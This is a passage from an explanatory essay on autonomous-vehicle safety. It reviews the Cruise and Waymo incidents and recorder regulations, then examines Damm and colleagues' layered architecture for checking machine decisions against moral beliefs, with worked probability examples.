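The remote staff's knowledge also did not reach the people managing the crisis. One operator later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator to confirm this. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, after looking at data from the remote centre.

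By the time Cruise briefed officials that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, Quinn Emanuel says that staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing it properly in three of the meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of the reports that NHTSA required one day and ten days after the crash.

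Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and its owner, GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had meant to deceive the regulators, but it did not interview them. The law professor Walker Smith (2024) observes that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

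California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 cars. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and the company then cut its workforce by 24%.

### Could a moral rule have helped?

Neither investigation traced its accident to a missing moral principle. In Tempe, a planner that distributes risk, such as Geisslinger's, would have had little risk to distribute, because the software predicted almost no chance of a collision until the last second and a half. In San Francisco, a ban on dragging people would have had no effect because the software did not register that anyone was under the car.

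The braking rule in Tempe involved a moral choice between protecting people from false alarms and protecting someone in the car's path, but Volvo's ordinary emergency braking already balanced the two better. In San Francisco, a rule to stay stopped after any collision that might have involved a pedestrian would have prevented the car from dragging the woman, and a car can follow that rule without moral reasoning at run time.

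### School buses: the rule was there

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo's driverless taxis broke this law at least 19 times in Austin between the start of the 2025 school year and December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In one case, School Bus Fleet reports, a taxi drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the taxi, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations happened after Waymo told the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during pickup and drop-off hours.

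NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the recall did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026 and later added a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

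One of these cases shows that a car can have the right rule, start to follow it and still break it. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up children on the morning of 12 January, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus.

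In this case the false belief came from the person who was supposed to correct the machine. The software had correctly stopped the car, but the design let that person's one answer end the stop. A more cautious design would keep the car still until its own sensors detected that the stop arms had folded in, whatever the agent answered. That would sometimes hold up traffic for a minute or two, but the delay matters much less than the risk to a child. The agent's error would not explain the other violations, and the NTSB had not determined their cause when it published the preliminary report.

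In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's safety chief said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus. But a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, as well as how many it passed. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can also recur in every car that runs the same version.

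### What the cars must record

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had stored its labels and predictions as well as video. Video alone would have shown a woman crossing a road and a car that failed to brake. A useful recorder, like the ethical black box proposed for robots, has to preserve how the machine interpreted its surroundings and what it predicted would happen.

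A new UN regulation on automated driving would require a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the recorder helps investigators determine who was in control and whether the car followed the right procedure when it tried to reach a safe stop. In February 2026, experts working on the rules agreed on definitions for recording "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*. A correction in April, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory for the seven seconds before and the seven seconds after a triggering event.

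That window would have covered Herzberg's crossing from the moment the car detected her. If the taxi's impact had triggered the recording in San Francisco, the window would have captured most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the final stop. The school-bus cases are harder to capture, because a car that drives smoothly past a bus may not trigger a recording. The Austin district documented its cases with cameras on the buses (Education Week, 2026). TRL calls it an open challenge to choose data that will also explain near misses.

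Besides recording, the regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules also rely on monitoring vehicles in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These duties address the organisational faults in Tempe more directly than any recorder could, though their effect will depend on how closely the authorities examine what manufacturers submit.

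The regulation is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted and take effect only if no more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months. The earliest possible date is therefore about 30 January 2027.

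The United States, where all of these cases happened, does not belong to that agreement. It has joined a separate 1998 agreement, which covers a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists similar requirements in the proposal for that regulation, including virtual, track and road tests and reporting after vehicles enter service. Each country has to write such a text into its own law before manufacturers must follow it.

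## A layered design for checking decisions against morals and changing beliefs

In 2024, Damm and colleagues published a reference architecture, a general plan that engineers adapt to a particular system. It requires a machine to keep several interpretations of a scene, test them continually, and check its decisions against moral beliefs. The architecture would rule out the design of Uber's software in Tempe, which held one label for Elaine Herzberg at a time and discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. It describes cars, pilots and whole hospitals in the same terms, so that engineers can analyse people and machines together.

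### Seven layers

In one example, an automated car on a country road believes that an injured person is lying in its lane 50 metres ahead. Something is approaching in the other lane, 250 metres away, and the car can't tell whether it is a truck or a tractor. The table applies the seven layers to this situation.

| Layer | Task | On the country road |
|---|---|---|
| Moral system | Choose and rank goals | Avoiding injury comes before arriving on time |
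| Reflection | Test beliefs, and compare decisions with the moral system | Is that a person? Is that a truck? |
| High-level planning | Work out which goals are attainable | Give up the planned arrival time |
| Strategy | Decide how to respond to each change in beliefs | Change lanes if there is room, otherwise brake |
| Manoeuvre selection | Decide when to carry out each action | Start the lane change now |
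| Reflexes | Control steering and brakes, and react to sudden danger | Turn the wheel |
| Integrity and health | Detect failures and attacks | Is the camera working? |

Each layer has its own goals and beliefs, and the lower layers can interrupt the higher ones. If the camera fails during the lane change, the bottom layer can cancel the manoeuvre and bring the car to a safe stop.

The moral layer depends on the system's role. Damm and colleagues describe a doctor who finishes an operation and drives home. As a driver, he follows traffic rules and loses access to the patient's data. When he passes an accident, he stops, returns to his role as a doctor and treats the victim. A machine could likewise have one set of goals for ordinary driving and another for a rescue.

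### Why moral beliefs stay fuzzy

Damm and colleagues expect machines to have only fuzzy or probabilistic moral beliefs, because neither traffic regulations nor the law on responsibility for accidents has a single clear reading. A fuzzy belief holds to a degree, so a gap of 1.3 metres might satisfy "leave the cyclist enough room" to degree 0.7. A probabilistic belief gives the chance that a judgment is correct, such as a 70% chance that local people would accept the manoeuvre. Asking more people could improve that estimate, but further measurement would not make the 1.3-metre gap clearly enough or clearly too little. The architecture allows both kinds of belief, and Damm and colleagues suggest that machines could learn them from data. Data on how people drive would also teach a car to speed, so someone would still have to decide which habits it should copy.

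Rakow and Schwammberger, who co-authored the architecture, had already worked on this problem for traffic in *Brake or Drive* (2023). They point out that traffic rules contradict each other and that several British rules are worded only as what drivers "should" do. They propose that a car sort its options into rough moral classes, such as "very good" or "slightly bad", and attach a confidence value to each classification. Confidence may be low because the sensors are unreliable or because moral considerations conflict, as in whether Robin Hood may steal for the poor. Lawmakers, manufacturers and owners could each supply a moral theory, with the lawmakers' ranked highest.

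The designers want the car to return the decision to a person when confidence is too low. This is sensible for a choice between saving fuel and saving time, but they acknowledge that there may be no time for a handover in one of their own examples, where a lorry's load is about to fall onto the road. The car would then have to act on a low-confidence moral judgment.

### When lower layers override a norm

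The moral layer can temporarily set a norm aside because of beliefs or goals in the layers below. Damm and colleagues give several examples:

- A driver under extreme stress ignores traffic rules and drives aggressively.
- A driver swerves to avoid a deer and forces oncoming traffic to brake hard.
- A mother breaks traffic rules on the way to her child in hospital.
- A cyber-attack makes a system behave in ways that don't reflect its morals.
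- A system charged with a rescue may violate traffic regulations.

Only the last is clearly a permission. The others describe how people and machines come to break norms, with or without good reason. A model that covers human drivers has to include such behaviour, but an engineer who builds a car needs to know which overrides to allow. The architecture has no test for this, so any sufficiently urgent goal could be used to justify an override.

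One safeguard is to require outside permission. In another example, a police officer evacuating a street finds an injured person and asks headquarters for authority to switch to a rescue role. If that role has its own rules, the officer doesn't have to suspend any norm. The rescue rules may allow driving through a red light but still forbid endangering pedestrians. A car's goals could work the same way, with the rescue role available only to vehicles that an emergency service has authorised.

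A fixed ranking is another safeguard. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) keeps safety rules at the top of a hierarchy and lets a car adapt lower rules to the local driving culture. Such a ranking could permit a car to cross a solid line to avoid a person, but would forbid the swerve around the deer if it put people in the other lane at greater risk.

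Others have studied when safety justifies breaking a traffic rule. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examine speeding and driving onto the pavement, and ask how automated vehicles could do either with appropriate transparency. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) treat conflicts between safety and road rules as exceptional cases that a car's planner must handle.

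A separate program can also review an override afterwards. The validator in *Mind the Gaps* (2025) compares a vehicle's action with what the rules of the road allowed. If an ambulance crosses a red light, the validator classifies the violation as mitigated, but it classifies the same action by an ordinary car as punishable. In this demonstration, the validator uses the same description of the scene as the vehicle. If that description wrongly showed that an ambulance was on an emergency call, the validator would excuse the violation. A useful review needs independent evidence, such as the dispatcher's records.

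It would also help to require more confidence in a belief that permits breaking a norm than in one that only calls for caution. A car may slow down on a 5% chance that someone is on the road, but it should require a much higher probability for any belief that permits it to drive onto a pavement.

Some overrides may be hard to recognize. In the mathematical part of the architecture, Damm and colleagues describe a car that sees other cars avoid a crowded junction by cutting across private land. The owner seems to accept this, so the car gradually becomes more certain that the route is available and changes its strategy. But the car has observed only that other drivers use the route and that nobody stops them. Whether it may do the same is a moral question, and a design that stores the answer as a fact about routes could bypass the moral layer.

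### Several possible worlds

The reflection layer tests whether beliefs are plausible. It compares readings from different sensors, checks new readings against earlier ones and against physical laws, and compares predictions with what happens next. It can also test a belief by experiment or request data from another system.

When the evidence fits more than one interpretation, the layer keeps several "possible worlds", each a consistent set of beliefs. On the country road, there is a truck in one world and a tractor in another. Suppose, for illustration, that passing the injured person takes six seconds and that the car drives at 60 km/h, a tractor at 40 and a truck at 80. The car would finish with 83 metres to spare if the vehicle is a tractor but only 17 if it is a truck. The car therefore has to plan for the truck, even if a tractor is more likely.

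People usually work with one interpretation of a situation and switch when it fails. A machine with enough computing power can evaluate a decision in every world it still considers possible. But it can't plan for the worst in every imaginable world. A self-driving car that did so would never move, because a child might be hiding behind any parked car. The reflection layer therefore has to discard unrealistic worlds, but the architecture doesn't specify how improbable a world must be before the machine may ignore it.

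### Bicycle, pedestrian, shopping bag

In the main example from Damm and colleagues, a false belief of this kind leads to a death. At night, an automated car detects an object about 120 metres ahead and assigns a probability of 0.8 that it is a bicycle and 0.2 that it is a pedestrian. At 75 metres, the car detects a pedestrian and slows down. It then classifies the object as very probably a shopping bag, returns to full speed and kills Jane Wilhelmson, who was crossing the road.

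The example doesn't include a sensor model, which is needed to calculate how much each new label should change the car's belief. The figures below, which are invented, give the probability of each label for each kind of object.

| Actual object | Label "bicycle" | Label "pedestrian" | Label "bag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shopping bag | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

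Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each class by the probability of the new label for that class, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After the label "pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 0.47

A bicycle is still slightly more likely, at 0.53. The next label, "bag", does not change these probabilities. The original probabilities for bicycle and pedestrian add up to 1, so the probability of a bag starts at zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies that zero, so a car that used it with these figures could never have classified the object as a bag.

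Engineers can avoid this problem by reserving some probability for objects they did not expect. The next table reserves 0.10 for the bag and keeps the ratio of bicycle to pedestrian at four to one. It compares a car that brakes only if "pedestrian" is the most likely class with one that brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.01.

| Latest label | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Bag | Acts on likeliest class | Acts above 0.01 |
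|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Pedestrian | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Bag | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Bag again | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.70 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Bag, third time | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Bag, fourth time | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 | Drives on | Drives on |

The first car never brakes, because "pedestrian" is never the most likely class. The second car brakes until the fourth "bag" label. Both rules count only pedestrians, as the car's goal does in the original example, but a bicycle usually has a person on or beside it. Counting both classes raises the estimated chance of a person after the first "bag" label from 0.36 to 0.77.

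Choosing the threshold is a moral judgment. If hitting a person is *h* times as bad as braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1/*h*. A threshold of 0.01 implies that hitting someone is 100 times as bad as braking, and that ratio seems far too low for a gentle stop on an empty road. Yet raising *h* to 10,000 would prolong the braking by only two "bag" labels, or a fifth of a second at ten labels a second.

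The assumption that the labels are independent matters much more. A camera that mistakes a woman for a bag in bad light will probably repeat the mistake in the next frame. If all four "bag" labels amount to one piece of evidence, the probability of a pedestrian is still 0.36. If the designer wrongly treats the labels as independent, the car can hit someone even when its moral priorities are good.

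The reflection layer is useful here because it can reject the whole sequence. Damm and colleagues note that no physical object turns from a woman into a bicycle and then a shopping bag. A person who saw such changes would conclude that their view was unreliable and drive more cautiously. A car could likewise slow down when the labels keep changing, whatever the latest label is. It would sometimes slow down for a real bag, and hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, so it makes sense to slow gently at first and brake harder as the distance shrinks.

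### Beliefs about beliefs

A car also has to predict what other people will do, which depends on what they believe. Damm and colleagues illustrate how such predictions can go wrong with a rescue after an explosion. A hospital believes that a nearby police station has helicopters and will send them, but the station has none available. Someone has tampered with the station's communications, so the station has the wrong location, believes that the hospital and another police station are closer, and leaves the rescue to them. The hospital and the station each make a reasonable decision based on what they expect the other to do, but the helicopters never arrive.

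Damm and colleagues represent such cases with traces. A trace records each system's actual state at each moment, along with its health, role, ranked goals, possible actions and partners. It also records each system's beliefs about the others. These beliefs are recorded in the same form, so they include beliefs about beliefs.

Damm and colleagues model the interaction between systems as a mathematical game, in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Each player has a private model of the game, which may be wrong and may change, whereas game theory usually assumes that all players know which game they are playing. They knew of no earlier work on players who each reason rationally within their own independent model.

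A shepherd example shows that changing an agent's model can change its best choice even when its goals stay the same. The shepherd wants the flock in a corral, the sheep want to stay near the shepherd, and both want to save energy. If the shepherd's model treats the sheep's movements as fixed, the best choice is to stand still, because walking to the corral uses energy and achieves nothing. If the model includes the sheep's reaction, the best choice is to walk to the corral, because the flock will follow.

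In the full model, the state of each agent consists of its current situation, including its beliefs, and its current strategy. This state can change in four ways:

- Time passes. If an agent believes that a car is moving at between 10 and 10.8 metres per second, its estimate of the car's position becomes 0.8 metres less precise every second.
- A measurement or message suddenly changes a belief.
- The agent makes a decision according to its strategy.
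- The agent replaces the strategy, for instance because its model of the game has changed.

Two cars can use such a model to cooperate. Suppose one can't stop in time for an obstacle in its lane, so it asks an oncoming car to move onto the hard shoulder. Until the oncoming car agrees, the first car's least bad option is to stay in lane and hit the obstacle, because swerving could cause a head-on collision. Once the other car agrees, swerving becomes the better choice. This works only if both cars believe they have an agreement, so a forged or misunderstood reply could be fatal.

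### A misheard instruction in the cockpit

*A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) applies the layers to a simulated Boeing 727 flight that Edwin Hutchins had analysed. The captain handled the radio, the first officer flew the aircraft, and the second officer looked after the engines and paperwork.

The captain asked to climb higher. The first officer expected permission and reached for the altitude alert knob, but the controller told the crew to contact another controller on a new radio frequency, and the first officer pulled back. The captain should have repeated the frequency to the controller but had not caught it. The first officer noticed and supplied it. The next controller cleared them to climb to 33,000 feet and asked them to hurry. The captain repeated only the altitude. At that moment, the people and the autopilot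 had different beliefs:

| Who or what | Belief about the climb |
|---|---|
| Controller | The crew has received an instruction to climb quickly |
| Captain | They may climb to 33,000 feet, and there was something else |
| First officer | They must climb quickly, and the captain missed this |
| Autopilot | The aircraft is climbing at a steady, efficient rate |

The captain asked what the last part was, and the first officer answered within about three seconds. The second officer then increased the thrust. The first officer's belief about what the captain had missed helped correct the error, although listening to the controller was not the first officer's job.

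Suppose the captain had not noticed the gap and the first officer had been busy. The controller might have taken the incomplete reply for ordinary shorthand and sent another aircraft through the altitude that the first should already have left. The captain would have chosen an efficient climb, while the controller would have spaced the aircraft for a fast climb. Each decision would have been good according to the private model behind it, but together they could have brought the two aircraft dangerously close.

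Everyone in this version puts safety first, so checking each person's decisions against their own moral beliefs would reveal nothing wrong. The fault would appear only when someone compared different people's beliefs. Damm and colleagues therefore allow engineers to treat two systems as one only if the systems' beliefs have no relevant differences and their actions don't conflict.

They also examined the cockpit with two standard hazard analysis methods. One lists possible failures and rates how likely and severe each is. The other applies guide words such as "no", "part of" and "too late" to each exchange of information. Applying "part of" to the reply to the controller identifies the captain's mistake.

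The simulated crew came to no harm, but a similar disagreement among the crew of Air France flight 447 ended in a crash. Ice blocked an airspeed sensor, and the autopilot switched off without explanation. According to Damm and colleagues, the pilots reached conflicting diagnoses and carried out incompatible emergency procedures, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea.

*Cyber Physical Games* (2024) shows mathematically that even agents that want to cooperate can make each other worse off when they ignore the unpredictable order of events in a physical system.

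### Why the design is hard to check

The number of beliefs about beliefs grows quickly with each level. With five cars, there are 20 beliefs of the form "A believes something about B". One level deeper, there are 80 of the form "A believes that B believes something about C", where C may be A again, and the next level has 320. Each may be a probability distribution that changes several times a second, and the definition sets no limit on the depth. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) partly addresses this problem for beliefs about whether other players are rational. It represents these beliefs as a graph and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the most compact version. A car would also need beliefs about positions and intentions, and its designers would probably have to stop after two or three levels.

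Incomplete information creates a second problem. *Detecting Unrealizability of Distributed Fault-tolerant Systems* (Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2015) explains that no algorithm can determine, for every specification of what a group of machines must achieve together, whether any set of programs could achieve it. This limit arises because each machine sees only part of what happens, unlike the limit in the halting problem. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) notes that two processes with different inputs are enough to create this limit.

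The exact condition is an "information fork", in which two processes each receive information from the surroundings that is hidden from the other. Two cars on opposite sides of a hill form a fork if each sees traffic that the other can't. The fork disappears if one car also receives everything the other sees. Sharing sensor data can therefore make a system easier to check as well as safer, provided the messages arrive intact.

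Some common methods search for a program that meets the specification by trying larger and larger ones, and they never stop if none exists. Finkbeiner and Tentrup developed a way to search for proof that no solution exists, including cases where components fail. Engineers can run both searches, although for some specifications neither may finish. As with the halting problem, they can still check one finished design.

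The third problem is that morals can be formalised in more than one way. Damm and colleagues say their model can support checks for moral violations only as far as the formal version captures what people meant. A checker might prove that a car always leaves cyclists "enough room" if that means 1.5 metres, but find violations if it means 2. Engineers could run the check with several interpretations and let people decide the cases where the results differ. This would show which moral disagreements affect the car's behaviour but would not settle them. Damm and Pretschner note in *Assuring Individual, Social, and Cultural Embeddedness of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, slides from an earlier project, that codes of conduct give engineers no guidance when values such as privacy and transparency conflict.

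### From a model to working tools

In 2024, Damm and colleagues described their mathematical model as "still abstract and devoid of any tooling". They did the cockpit analysis by hand, as an illustration, and it contains an inconsistency that software could easily have caught. They rated a misunderstanding between the pilots and one between a pilot and the controller as equally likely and severe, but classed the first as a high risk and the second as a medium one.

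Some parts of the design already worked separately. Damm and Pretschner report a demonstration that inferred drivers' frustration from brain measurements and video and used it to guide automated cars' strategies. Rakow and Schwammberger planned to use model checking to find conflicts between traffic rules. They would begin with the rules alone, without roads or weather, and resolve each conflict before adding detail to the model. This keeps the early checks small, although a conflict found without context may not exist on a real road.

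*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) treats moral conflicts in a similar way. It adds an imaginary second agent that represents the car's moral and social obligations. A conflict of values, in which every available option compromises something important, then becomes a conflict between two agents' goals. Engineers could look for it with methods designed for conflicts between road users. According to the paper, the main difficulty is resolving these conflicts, because a car must respect its values without putting them first in every decision.

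It is unclear whether anyone has since built software for the full architecture. A first version would only need to keep several interpretations of an object, lower the car's speed when they conflict, and record every override. That would be enough to test the two upper layers on a real road.
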